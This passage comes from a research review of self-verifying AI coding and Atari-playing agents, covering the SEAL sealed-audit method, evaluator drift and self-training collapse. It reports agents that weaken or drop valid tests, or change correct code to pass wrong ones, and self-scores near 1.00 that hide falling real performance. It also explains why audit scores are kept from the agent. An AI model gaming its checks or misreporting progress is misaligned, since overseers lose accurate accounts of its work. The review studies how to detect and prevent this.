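Missing inputs are probably not the whole explanation. He and colleagues tried to predict on which tasks the system would pass over a correct program. Measures based mainly on the number of tests and the share with unsorted lists gave a task where this happened a higher risk score than a task where it didn't only 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Adding information about how the 64 programs scored on the tests raised this to 85%. The count of unsorted lists is also based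 only on inputs, so it includes tests that have a suitable input but a wrong expected answer.

The models in this study are old and small by current standards. All of them date from 2023 or 2024, and the largest with a published size has 32 billion parameters. A stronger model might notice that the false sentence doesn't fit the rest of the task. Within the Qwen family, however, larger models were not consistently less affected. The increase in passed-over programs shrank from 14.0 points for the smallest model to 6.0 for the largest on MBPP, but grew from 0.4 points for the 7B model to 7.3 for the 32B model on HumanEval+.

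The experiment also differs from an ordinary misreading because the researchers told the models something false that was reasonable to believe. A model that misreads a correct description can still correct itself by rereading it. He et al. don't claim to measure how often false premises occur in practice.

### Checks that don't rely on the premise

He and colleagues also tried to recover the correct programs that the system had not selected, mainly with Qwen-7B on HumanEval+, where a perfect selector would have reached 89.86%.

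| Change to the system | Correct after selection |
|---|---|
| None | 77.03% |
| More tests from the same test writer | 78.00% |
| New programs, but selection by the original tests | 77.70% |
| New programs, preferred when the test scores are close | 81.08% |
| New programs and a robustness reviewer | 81.76% |
| New programs and several kinds of robustness review | 82.43% |

He and colleagues told a model to write the new programs without relying on convenient assumptions. A robustness reviewer, GPT-4o-mini, then checked each program for dependence on properties of the input that the task doesn't require. They call the reviewer premise-agnostic because they told it not to suspect any particular statement. The system combined the reviewer's ratings with the test scores.

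These results suggest that evidence from a different source helps more than extra tests from the same source, but the gains are small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 148 tasks, so the reviewer's gain of 4.73 points amounts to seven tasks, one more than the gain from simply preferring new programs. The corresponding gains on LiveCodeBench, a set of newer programming problems, were between zero and 1.36 points.

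The instructions for the new programs also left out the false sentence and named sortedness as an assumption to avoid. A system that has misread its task wouldn't get this help, because it hasn't identified its mistake. The reviewer had also read the description without the false sentence, but this mattered less. Restoring the sentence lowered the share of correct selections only from 81.08% to 80.41% in that comparison.

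### When the tests and the code agree

Yu and colleagues studied an agent that can revise both its code and its tests. They did not plant any false belief in it. The agent writes tests for a function missing from a Python project, then writes the function. It runs the tests and revises either the function or the tests, for up to ten rounds. The final function counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests, which the agent never sees.

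On 455 functions, the agent failed 99 times with GPT-5-mini, 42 times with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 185 times with Qwen3-Coder-30B. Most were what Yu and colleagues call matched failures, in which the function passes the agent's tests but fails the project's. In these cases, the agent had no failing tests left from which to detect the error.

Yu and colleagues then ran the agent's tests on the project's original, correct function. In some matched failures, the original function passed, so the agent's tests were valid but too weak to catch the mistake. In others, it failed, which suggests the agent had written wrong expected answers. Both outcomes occurred with all three models.

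Not every matched failure comes from a shared assumption. The agent may have left out some inputs only because its instructions were to concentrate on normal usage rather than obscure edge cases. One could check by showing the agent an input on which its function fails and asking for the right output. If it answers correctly, it had only neglected the case, but if it repeats the function's wrong answer, the same misunderstanding probably affected both the function and the tests. Yu and colleagues think the main problem is that the agent doesn't fully understand the task and the project.

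The agent changed correct code to pass a wrong test, or dropped a valid test so that wrong code would pass, in only 3% to 8% of its failures.

Its tests were also useful overall. The table compares the full agent with one that writes the function directly and one that writes tests first but can't revise them.

| Model | No tests | Tests that the agent can't change | Tests that the agent can revise |
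|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 68.4% | 70.1% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.6% | 79.6% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 53.0% | 57.4% | 59.3% |

For two of the models, most of the improvement came only when the agent could correct its tests. DeepSeek gained the most, and it often kept working after its code first passed.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Most people can check a completed sudoku in a few minutes, even if solving it would take them an hour. A system's tests might likewise catch mistakes that the system couldn't avoid when writing the program.

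This argument is good when the checker knows what counts as a correct answer, as anyone checking a sudoku does. The check in the shop example is just as easy, because it only compares a price with £50, but the programmer will use the wrong price and approve the wrong delivery charge. Comparing more carefully won't help, because the mistake is about which price to use. Similarly, the model that Chauhan and colleagues trained to misread "at most n" as "less than n" could check every number in a list and still wrongly reject n.

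Writing tests can still help an author notice a misunderstanding. Yu and colleagues compared two prompts for programming problems, one of which told the model to work out test cases before writing the program. The success rate was 0.6 to 1.7 points higher with that prompt, even though nobody ran the tests. Working through a concrete case may reveal a question that the general description left open. A programmer who writes down an order for £60 with a £15 discount may realise that the rule is unclear and ask the shop.

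Some checks also don't require knowing the right answer. Shuffling a list shouldn't change its median, so a tool that shuffles every input could expose the median program that doesn't sort, even if the program's author believes all lists arrive sorted. But someone must first know that order doesn't matter for this task, because the same check would raise a false alarm if the task were to return the first entry. And only the shop can say which price it uses for free delivery.

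## An experiment in which agents rewrote both policy and tests

Yu and colleagues studied agents that revised their tests while writing one function at a time. In a July 2026 preprint, Guo and colleagues studied a longer loop, in which an agent repeatedly rewrites the same policy and its tests, starting each time from the last accepted version. They asked whether such an agent can reliably tell that its new version is better.

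### Programs that play Atari games

Seven language models wrote programs to play five old Atari video games: Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Pong is a simple form of table tennis. Each run started with a weak program and a first set of tests. In each of ten rounds, the model read its code, tests and test results, then submitted new versions of the code and the tests.

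Guo and colleagues measured deployment performance by having the final policy play 30 complete games that the agent never saw. They changed the conditions in these games, for example by adding sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

This change matters because the original Atari console had no source of randomness. The same moves always lead to the same result, so a program can score well by replaying a memorised sequence without looking at the screen. *Learning Beyond Gradients* mentions a program of roughly this kind, which scored 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge by following a fixed route of 86 steps. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) proposed sticky actions as a standard way to expose such programs, and tested the method with a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In Space Invaders,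 the score of an algorithm that memorises sequences fell from 1,432 points to 148, about the level of random play. A neural network that reacts to the screen scored 673 without sticky actions and 687 with them. The hidden conditions are therefore a fair test of programs that respond to what happens in the game, though they penalise programs that need exact timing.

Guo and colleagues' agents had less outside feedback than agents in some other experiments, and had to rely mainly on the results of tests they had written themselves. When Codex built its Breakout player for Weng, it could use the game's real score and videos of its play. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit policy programs, also hides its final evaluation but gives the agents feedback from training.

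### The verifier-deployment gap

Guo and colleagues call it a verifier-deployment gap when the self-score is high but deployment performance is low, falling or unable to recover. The table shows each program's average score in the hidden games after ten rounds in which nothing protected the old version. The last column gives the lowest and highest of the model's five final self-scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

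| Model | Breakout | Pong | Space Invaders | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | Self-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1.7 | −20.7 | 148.0 | 68.4 | 307.3 | – |
| Human player | 30.5 | 14.6 | 1,668.7 | 42,054.7 | 6,951.6 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | −21.0 | 310.0 | 110.0 | 203.7 | 0.71 to 0.97 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | −16.2 | 282.3 | 71.3 | 1,572.3 | 0.70 to 0.91 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | −21.0 | 136.8 | 0.0 | 364.4 | 0.75 to 0.92 |
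| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | −21.0 | 69.8 | 80.0 | 345.3 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.0 | −21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 180.0 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | −21.0 | 270.0 | 100.0 | 550.3 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | −21.0 | 271.8 | 0.0 | 879.0 | 1.00 in every game |

All 35 final self-scores were at least 0.70, yet 15 of the policies scored below random play. Six of those 15 were only 0.3 points below it. They are Pong programs that lost every point and so got the lowest possible score, −21.0, while random play scores −20.7.

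Five others scored zero in Breakout, Space Invaders or Seaquest. Players can't lose points in these games, so an average of zero means the program never scored in any hidden game. Random play earns 148 points in Space Invaders. A program that earns none has probably stopped playing in any useful sense, perhaps because of a bug. Sticky actions are unlikely to be the main reason. The remaining four policies scored between 47% and 92% of what random play earns.

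The comparison with random play is also slightly uneven, because the random player seems never to have been tested under the hidden conditions. For the four games that appear in both papers, Guo and colleagues' random and human scores match those in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), which took them from an older study. However, repeating some random moves probably wouldn't change the random player's score much.

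The gap is hard to measure because the self-score is a fraction and the game score is in points. A self-score of 1.00 doesn't contradict a Breakout score of 7.4, since the tests may correctly check simple behaviour and a poor player may pass them all. Guo and colleagues mostly report the two numbers side by side, but in one chart they divide each model's Breakout score by the highest in the group. On that scale, Doubao's 19.1 becomes 1.0 and its gap disappears, although a human player scores 30.5.

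A higher self-score did not always go with better play. In Ms. Pac-Man, Gemini's program scored the most points by far but had the lowest self-score, 0.81. Two programs with self-scores of 1.00 scored only 550 and 879 points. But each model had set its own tests, so their self-scores are not directly comparable. Following a single agent over time avoids some of this problem.

### Failure to discover and failure to retain

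A Pong program that scored −21.0 and had never scored higher would be a failure to discover, because its tests were nearly saturated before the agent had found a useful policy. Guo and colleagues contrast this with a failure to retain, in which the agent finds a useful policy and later edits it away while its tests still pass.

In one of DeepSeek's Breakout runs, the agent failed to retain its gains. The policy reached a deployment score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. It passed nearly all of the agent's own tests throughout, so the self-score did not reveal either drop.

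Guo and colleagues say that in failures to retain, the tests come to share the new policy's mistaken assumptions. The trace fits that explanation, but it would look the same if the tests had been too easy from the start and all four versions had passed them. One could check by running the final policy on the tests that accompanied the 18.1 version. If it failed them, the agent must have changed the tests in a way that hid the loss. If it passed, those tests had never checked for whatever made that version better.

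They also conclude that weaker agents tend to damage strategies they have already found, while stronger agents are more stable but still misjudge the hidden conditions. The evidence for greater stability is mixed. In one set of Breakout results, GPT-5.5, probably the strongest of the four models tested there, fell 9.5 points from its peak of 17.0, a loss of 56%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost about a third of its peak score.

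### Safeguards that rely on the agent's own tests

A developer might hope to prevent these losses without any outside test. Guo and colleagues tried three ways of doing so.

The simplest rule lets the agent strengthen its tests but never weaken them. This stops the agent from raising its self-score by deleting failed tests or relaxing their requirements. But it can still add many strict tests of situations that hardly matter in the real game.

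Another rule requires the candidate to beat a trivial baseline, to catch empty tests that any program would pass. But a policy that has lost half its skill may still beat the baseline easily, so the rule doesn't protect earlier progress.

The third safeguard is a gate that uses the self-tests to accept or reject each candidate. After a rejection, the system restores both the previous policy and the previous tests. This protects the old version only when the agent's own tests detect that the new one is worse.

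### SEAL: one test that the agent can't see

Guo and colleagues propose the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), which adds a sealed audit, a fixed test that the developers keep hidden from the agent. The agent still writes tests and uses them to find bugs, but the system no longer uses those tests to choose which version to keep.

In each round, the agent submits a candidate policy and its tests. The system checks that they are valid, then runs the tests and records the score, but doesn't use it to decide whether to keep the candidate or the incumbent. It then has both versions play the same set of hidden games. The final evaluation uses separate games, so it never influences which version is kept.

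Let b be the incumbent's average audit score and c the candidate's. The system accepts the candidate if

c ≥ b − δ, where δ = max(δ_min, ρ|b|).

The slack δ is the largest drop in score that the system tolerates. It is either a fixed minimum, δ_min, or a fraction ρ of the absolute value of the incumbent's score, b, whichever is larger. The formula uses the absolute value because scores can be negative, as in Pong. Without some slack, the system would often reject a candidate that was just as good as the incumbent, because of chance variation in the games.

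Suppose the minimum slack is 0.5 points and ρ is 10%. If the incumbent scores 12 in the audit, the slack is 1.2, so any candidate that scores at least 10.8 will replace it. If a candidate scores less, the system restores the old policy and the old tests. Either way, the agent learns only whether the system accepted its submission.

The slack lets losses accumulate, because the system compares each candidate with the current incumbent and not with the best version so far. After it accepts a candidate that scores 10.8, the next one needs only 9.72. Ten such steps in a row could lower the audit score by about 65%, even though each loss was within the limit. The rule also can't reject a program for playing badly if the incumbent already has the lowest possible score, such as a Pong program that loses every point.

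SEAL rests on four design conditions, each of which is meant to block a different route to failure:

| Condition | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The developers fix the audit's cases and conditions | The agent choosing easy cases |
| The agent never sees those cases, conditions or scores | The agent adapting its policy to the audit |
| The agent receives only "accept" or "reject" | The audit score becoming a new target |
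| The system keeps the old version after a clear loss | A worse policy entering the next round |

Even a one-word answer reveals something about the audit, and using the same audit repeatedly reveals more. An audit's average can also hide losses on particular cases, so *SAGE* (2026) compares two versions case by case and accepts a change only if its gains reliably outweigh its losses.

The audit is an ordinary scoring program, so SEAL doesn't need another language model or a person to judge each candidate. In an Atari game, the audit can rely mostly on the game's score, but for many other tasks, developers have no trustworthy measure of the whole.

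### Results in Breakout

Guo and colleagues compared all the safeguards in Breakout, using six of the models and three runs of each. The table gives the average deployment score. The number after ± is half the difference between the best and worst of the three runs.

| Model | No protection | Tests may only get stronger | Must beat a trivial baseline | Self-test gate | SEAL | SEAL with audit scores revealed |
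|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
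| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

Under each of the two simplest rules, four of the six models did worse than with no protection, although the final self-scores stayed between 0.78 and 1.00. The gap remained even when the agent could only make its tests stronger, which suggests that deleting or weakening tests is not the only cause.

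SEAL had the highest average for every model, although DeepSeek did equally well when the agent could see the audit scores. Gemini's average rose from 7.9 to 30.0, about the level of the human player. Self-scores were high with or without SEAL, so its advantage didn't come from better self-tests. Kimi had the lowest self-score in the comparison, 0.43, when it scored 17.5, which was better than it did under any condition without an outside audit.

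With only three runs per model, chance could affect the results a lot. The averages and half-ranges put limits on the individual scores. Gemini's worst run with SEAL scored at least 17 and its best unprotected run at most about 9, so the two groups don't overlap. Kimi's groups probably don't either. For the other four models, the best unprotected run did about as well as the worst run with SEAL, or better.

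Even when all three runs with SEAL beat all three unprotected runs, that isn't strong evidence, because it would happen by luck 1 time in 20 if SEAL made no difference. The agreement between models is more convincing. If each model were equally likely to do better with or without SEAL, all six averages would favour SEAL only 1 time in 64.

Variation between runs is another reason for caution. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five learning algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They drew small groups of runs, like those in published studies, and found that the median scores varied enough to rank the algorithms in the wrong order. They estimated that a reliable median would take 50 to 100 runs. Their algorithms trained neural networks, so that estimate doesn't directly apply to agents that edit code.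 But Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, also found variation between runs of agents that improve by keeping written notes, and found that the self-improvement loop can amplify it.

### Revealing the audit scores

To find out whether secrecy matters, Guo and colleagues ran a version of SEAL that showed the agent the numerical audit scores after a rejection. This version did worse than the sealed one with five of the six models and no better with the sixth. The largest difference was for Doubao, whose average fell from 35.1 to 12.7.

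That drop looks less certain given the half-range of 26.0. One of Doubao's three sealed runs must have scored at least 52, while another scored no more than 18, so one or two unusually good runs could account for much of the difference. Across all six models, revealing the scores lowered the average from 21.5 to 15.4. Without Doubao, the average fell from 18.8 to 15.9. The direction of the change supports keeping the scores secret, but three runs per model are too few to establish how much secrecy helps.

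The version that revealed its scores still did better than having no protection with five of the six models. An outside test may lose some of its value if an agent can see its scores, but still be useful.

### How much comes from keeping the old version

SEAL differs from an unprotected system in two ways. It evaluates candidates with outside evidence, and it can keep the incumbent when a candidate looks worse. The self-test gate can also keep the incumbent but has no outside evidence, so comparing the three should help separate the effect of outside evidence from the effect of being able to keep the incumbent.

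The main Breakout experiment isn't well suited to this, because some conditions gave the agents more chances to submit a candidate than others. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison with the same number of chances in every condition. Four models took part in the smaller comparison, and the table gives their average deployment score in both experiments.

| | No protection | Self-test gate | SEAL |
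|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, same four models | 7.5 | 10.1 | 18.3 |
| Equal numbers of proposals | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

When both methods had the same number of proposals, SEAL raised the average by 7.7 points and the self-test gate alone raised it by 6.2, so about 80% of the gain was available without any outside audit. SEAL's lead was 1.5 points, down from 8.2 in the main experiment. With DeepSeek, the self-test gate did slightly better than SEAL (16.4 compared with 16.2).

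Additional proposals may have helped SEAL in the main experiment, but chance could also explain much of the difference between the two experiments. With the self-test gate, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.2 in the main experiment, with very little variation, but scored 19.9 in the smaller one. With SEAL, MiniMax scored 13.5 in the main experiment and only 2.5 in the smaller one. Guo and colleagues call the smaller comparison a pilot and report no ranges for it. Each of its results may come from a single run, since the unprotected DeepSeek result matches the run that ended at 12.2.

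Guo and colleagues also measured how far each final policy had fallen from the best one accepted earlier in the run. The average loss was 6.9 points without protection, 0.5 with the self-test gate and 0.4 with SEAL. A small loss alone doesn't show that a gate makes good decisions, because a gate that rejected every candidate would lose nothing, so the peaks matter too. They averaged 14.6 without protection, 14.4 with the self-test gate and 15.7 with SEAL. The unprotected agents had found policies about as good as those found with the self-test gate, and then lost them. Most of SEAL's remaining lead of 1.5 points came from a higher peak, which could easily be luck with only four models.

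The self-test gate did not protect every policy. It rejected none of MiniMax's candidates, and the final policy scored 1.4 points below its peak. SEAL rejected eight of MiniMax's candidates, and the final policy stayed at its peak. That peak was only 2.5, because the agent had not found a good policy for the gate to preserve.

Research on robots also suggests that a new version is worth checking against the old one. In *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), models improved the code that controls a robot by trying it out and revising it. On one set of tasks, dropping the check for regressions lowered success in the final tests. On another, choosing revisions by their results in training led to gains on tests that the agent hadn't seen. The evidence was whether the robot had succeeded, and this was enough to preserve most of the gains even without detailed diagnostics from the simulator.

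These results don't support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that some outside test is necessary whenever an agent controls its own verification. Their self-test gate protected much of what the agents had found, at least in the pilot. The gate was less reliable in the main experiment. Of the five models that finished, three did slightly or much worse with it than with no protection. An outside audit is still the safer choice if the developers can build one.

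### When the audit chooses the worse policy

An outside audit can also be wrong. Guo and colleagues followed DeepSeek with SEAL in Breakout beyond ten rounds. The system accepted two early policies and rejected all 19 later candidates. Those 19 scored between 5.7 and 8.0 in the audit, well below the incumbent, so most of the rejections were probably right.

SEAL's second acceptance was a mistake. The audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2, but deployment performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8, which left the final policy only slightly better than the unprotected run's 12.2. Slack didn't cause this error, because the new policy had beaten the one it replaced in the audit.

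The audit uses a limited sample of hidden games, so a candidate can do better on them by luck or because it suits those particular conditions. The deployment score is an average over 30 games, so part of the drop from 17.6 to 13.8 may also be due to chance. An audit helps only to the extent that better and worse candidates get different results on it, as the bound on visible evidence implied. SEAL can prevent large losses that the audit detects, but it can't guarantee that every accepted version is an improvement.

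### Results in three other games

Guo and colleagues also compared SEAL with no protection in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Space Invaders, using four models.

| Game | Model | No protection | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 204 ± 140 | 1,092 ± 213 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Gemini-3-Flash | 1,572 ± 1,652 | 1,713 ± 763 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | MiniMax-M2.7 | 364 ± 260 | 552 ± 237 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | GPT-5.5 | 779 ± 320 | 801 ± 410 |
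| Pong | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −21 | −21 |
| Pong | Gemini-3-Flash | −16 | −4 |
| Pong | MiniMax-M2.7 | −21 | −21 |
| Pong | GPT-5.5 | −21 | −6 |
| Space Invaders | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 310 ± 31 | 297 ± 22 |
| Space Invaders | Gemini-3-Flash | 282 ± 44 | 392 ± 37 |
| Space Invaders | MiniMax-M2.7 | 137 ± 135 | 315 ± 44 |
| Space Invaders | GPT-5.5 | 272 ± 49 | 640 ± 28 |

SEAL did better in nine of the 12 comparisons, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. One of the nine is doubtful because the paper gives the unprotected GPT-5.5 score in Ms. Pac-Man as 779 in these results but 879 in its overview of all five games. If 879 is correct, SEAL's 801 is worse.

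The strength of the evidence also varies. DeepSeek's gain in Ms. Pac-Man and GPT-5.5's in Space Invaders are much larger than the variation between runs. Gemini's gain of 141 points in Ms. Pac-Man is far smaller than the half-range of 1,652. The Pong results have no ranges, which suggests that some or all of them come from single runs.

In nine of the 12 comparisons, the final policy also fell less from its peak with SEAL, so better retention probably explains part of the advantage in these games too. But Guo and colleagues report results for the self-test gate only for Breakout. The gate may have prevented many of the same losses in the other games, in which case the gains would be weak evidence for the value of an outside audit.

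## Evaluators that change together with what they judge

SEAL's audit stays the same for a whole run, so the system can compare a score from round nine with one from round two. In many other systems, the judge is a language model that changes during the run, either because it is the model in training or because the system improves it alongside the policy. A higher score may then mean that the policy has improved or that the judge now gives the same output a higher score.

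### Rescoring both versions with both judges

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran two automated searches for programs that write scientific papers. One search judged the papers with a fixed reviewer, while the other kept improving its reviewer. Each search also produced a final reviewer. The table gives the share of each writing program's papers that these two final reviewers accepted.

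| | Reviewer from the first search | Reviewer from the second search |
|---|---|---|
| Writer from the search with a fixed reviewer | 64% | 10% |
| Writer from the search with a changing reviewer | 86% | 31% |

Both reviewers accepted more papers by the second writer than by the first. But the second writer's own reviewer is much stricter, so scoring each writer only with the reviewer from its own search would make the first writer look twice as good (64% compared with 31%).

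The apparent fall of 33 points splits into two parts, as the change in self-score did when a system edited its tests. Replacing the reviewer subtracts 54 points (64% to 10% for the first writer), and then replacing the writer adds 21 (10% to 31% under the stricter reviewer). In the other order, replacing the writer adds 22 points and replacing the reviewer subtracts 55.

A gate can use the same method if the system keeps the old judge. The gate scores the incumbent and the candidate with both judges, which takes four scores instead of two, and accepts the candidate only if it wins under both. If the judges disagree about which version is better, the developers need other evidence. If they agree, the difference can't come from one judge being more generous, but both may still share a preference that has nothing to do with quality. The two reviewers in the table ran on the same language model,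 GPT-5.5.

### The gate as a filter on training data

When the model in training is also the judge, its verdicts often determine what it learns from next. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, describe this with a simple formula. Let p(c | x) be the probability that the model writes program c for task x, and r(x, c) the probability that the gate accepts it. The accepted programs then follow the distribution

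q(c | x) = p(c | x) · r(x, c) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the share of all programs for that task that the gate accepts. The next model learns to imitate q.

Suppose 40% of a model's programs are correct, and the gate accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54% of all programs (0.36 + 0.18), and 67% of those are correct. A model that imitated the accepted programs perfectly would write correct programs 67% of the time, and a second round with the same gate would raise this to 86%. By Bayes' rule, each round multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 3, the likelihood ratio of a pass (90% / 30%).

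If the gate accepts everything, q equals p, and the next model trains on the same mixture as it would without a gate. Song and colleagues prove that this also holds for any gate that accepts all of the model's programs for a task at the same rate. For example, a gate that accepts a quarter of the correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones leaves the share of correct programs at 40%, even though it rejects three quarters of all programs. Song and colleagues argue that self-review tends to become this kind of gate, because the model's standard for good code changes with the code it writes.

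With perfect imitation and no gate, the formula keeps the share of correct programs at 40% forever, so it doesn't explain why a model would get worse. But real training uses a finite sample, which can miss rare solutions. If a model writes a certain solution once in 5,000 attempts on average, a sample of 5,000 programs has a 37% chance of not containing it, and the next model may then lose it.

Song and colleagues also work out when self-review is nearly as good as an external check. Let ε be the largest difference between the self-review gate's and the external gate's probabilities of accepting any program, and let z be the smallest share of the model's output that the external gate accepts on any task. The total variation distance between the two resulting sets of training data is then at most ε/z. If ε is 0.05, this limit is 0.1 when the external gate accepts half of the output and 0.5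 when it accepts a tenth. The same error in the judge can therefore do more harm as the model gets worse.

### Five rounds of training on a model's own code

To test these ideas, Song and colleagues retrained four code models (1.1 to 7 billion parameters) on their own output. In each of five rounds, the model wrote programs, a gate selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection. One condition had no review. Two others used fixed external checks. One checked whether a program compiled, and the other checked whether it met limits on length and repetition.

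The other two used self-review. The perplexity gate kept the quarter of programs whose text the model predicted best. The yes/no gate scored each program by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the verdicts "good" and "bad", and kept the quarter with the highest scores.

The table tracks the smallest model, SantaCoder. It gives the share of MBPP+ problems the model solved and the share of programs the perplexity gate accepted. MBPP+ is a version of the MBPP tasks with extra tests.

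| Round | No review | Compilation | Length and repetition | Perplexity | Yes/no | Accepted by the perplexity gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 29.4% | 29.4% | 29.4% | 29.4% | 29.4% | – |
| 1 | 17.2% | 10.3% | 18.3% | 14.3% | 6.1% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 6.1% | 20.1% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 8.2% | 3.4% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 22.0% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 1.9% | 22.9% |
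| 5 | 1.9% | 3.4% | 6.9% | 3.2% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

In the paper's tables, acceptance rose while correctness fell under the perplexity gate, which accepted 16.7% of SantaCoder's programs in the first round and 23.5% in the fifth, while the MBPP+ score fell from 14.3% to 3.2%. The survey by Pu and colleagues cites the experiment for this pattern. The paper's abstract names the yes/no gate as the clearest case, but that gate always kept the top quarter, and its tabulated acceptance rate is 25% in every round.

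Even this rise is hard to interpret, because a gate that keeps the least surprising quarter should also accept 25% every time. Something other than the model's judgement may have changed. With another model, StarCoder2, the acceptance rate hardly changed (24.4% in the first round and 24.2% in the fifth), although its scores fell just as clearly. A better test of self-review would compare how often accepted and rejected programs are correct in each round.

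Much of the damage also came in the first round, before the judge had trained on any of its own output, so drift in the judge can't explain it. On HumanEval+, SantaCoder fell from 17.1% to between 7.9% and 11.0% after that round, whichever gate was used.

Averaging the four models' final scores gives this comparison:

| | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 27.6% | 43.9% |
| No review | 8.8% | 12.2% |
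| Compilation | 10.8% | 8.1% |
| Length and repetition | 8.7% | 9.9% |
| Perplexity | 9.1% | 10.5% |
| Yes/no | 12.7% | 8.6% |

Every model finished below its starting score on both benchmarks in every condition, so an external check alone isn't enough. The formula shows why compilation did so little. Many wrong programs compile, so they pass the gate along with correct ones. The gate did preserve what it measured. In samples of 500 programs, the share that ran, or failed only because they could not import a library, was 88% after one round with the compilation gate and 89% after ten. Without review, the share fell from 55% to 35% in five rounds.

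The averages don't support Song and colleagues' conclusion that stable training of this kind requires external verification, or their claim that models collapse fastest without review. The unreviewed models finished highest on MBPP+, and the models with the yes/no self-review finished highest on HumanEval+. The differences are also small. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the yes/no gate's four-point lead over no review is about six problems per model. None of the gates ran the programs against known correct answers, which would have been a much stronger external check.

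### Majority votes as an answer key

A model can also supply its own answer key without reviewing anything. In R-Zero, for example, the model's most common answer to each question counts as correct, and the system rewards answers that match it. If the most common answer changes during training, the key changes too.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 20% of the time. The vote will usually be right, and training will push the 40% towards 100%. On another question, suppose one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time and the correct one 30%. The vote will usually pick the wrong answer, and training will push the correct one towards zero. Agreement rises on both questions, so the system records progress on both.

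The change in accuracy depends on how often the vote is right. In a set of questions like these two, accuracy can rise from 36% to 60% if the vote is right on 60% of them, but it can fall from 32% to 20% if the vote is right on only 20%.

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the questions of mathematics benchmarks, rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority vote rather than the official answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B more than doubled its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition. It exceeded what the original model had achieved by voting, so learning from some questions must have helped with others. Wrong votes can also do less harm than one might expect. If a model gives ten wrong answers and only three agree, those three are wrongly rewarded, but the other seven rightly get no reward.

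The improvement may not last. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) found that this training at first worked about as well as training on the correct answers. With longer training, accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to give the same answer to every question, which produces perfect agreement. R-Zero's decline over ten rounds may be partly due to the same weakness, although its questions were also getting worse.

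Taking all the votes before training begins would prevent this collapse, because the model could no longer change the key. But the key would keep its wrong answers and would not improve as the model learned more.

### Why let the evaluator change at all

In a July 2026 account of their work, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue that a fixed evaluator, which may look like the obvious choice after these results, limits how far a system can improve because a fixed test eventually becomes saturated. Their own long searches with a fixed evaluator stalled in this way.

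Some tasks have no existing test. No program can check whether a scientific paper is good, but journals and conferences have left many records of which papers they accepted. Developers can use such records to test an AI reviewer and then use the reviewer to score an AI writer. But as the writer improves or changes its style, the reviewer may stop being useful.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its judge

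The Red Queen Gödel Machine is a system for improving agents and their evaluators together. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis by the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who proposed in 1973 that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. The system grows an archive of workspaces, each containing the code of one or more task agents, one or more evaluators, and an agent that edits the workspace. It uses clade metaproductivity, the measure based on an agent's descendants, to choose which workspace to modify.

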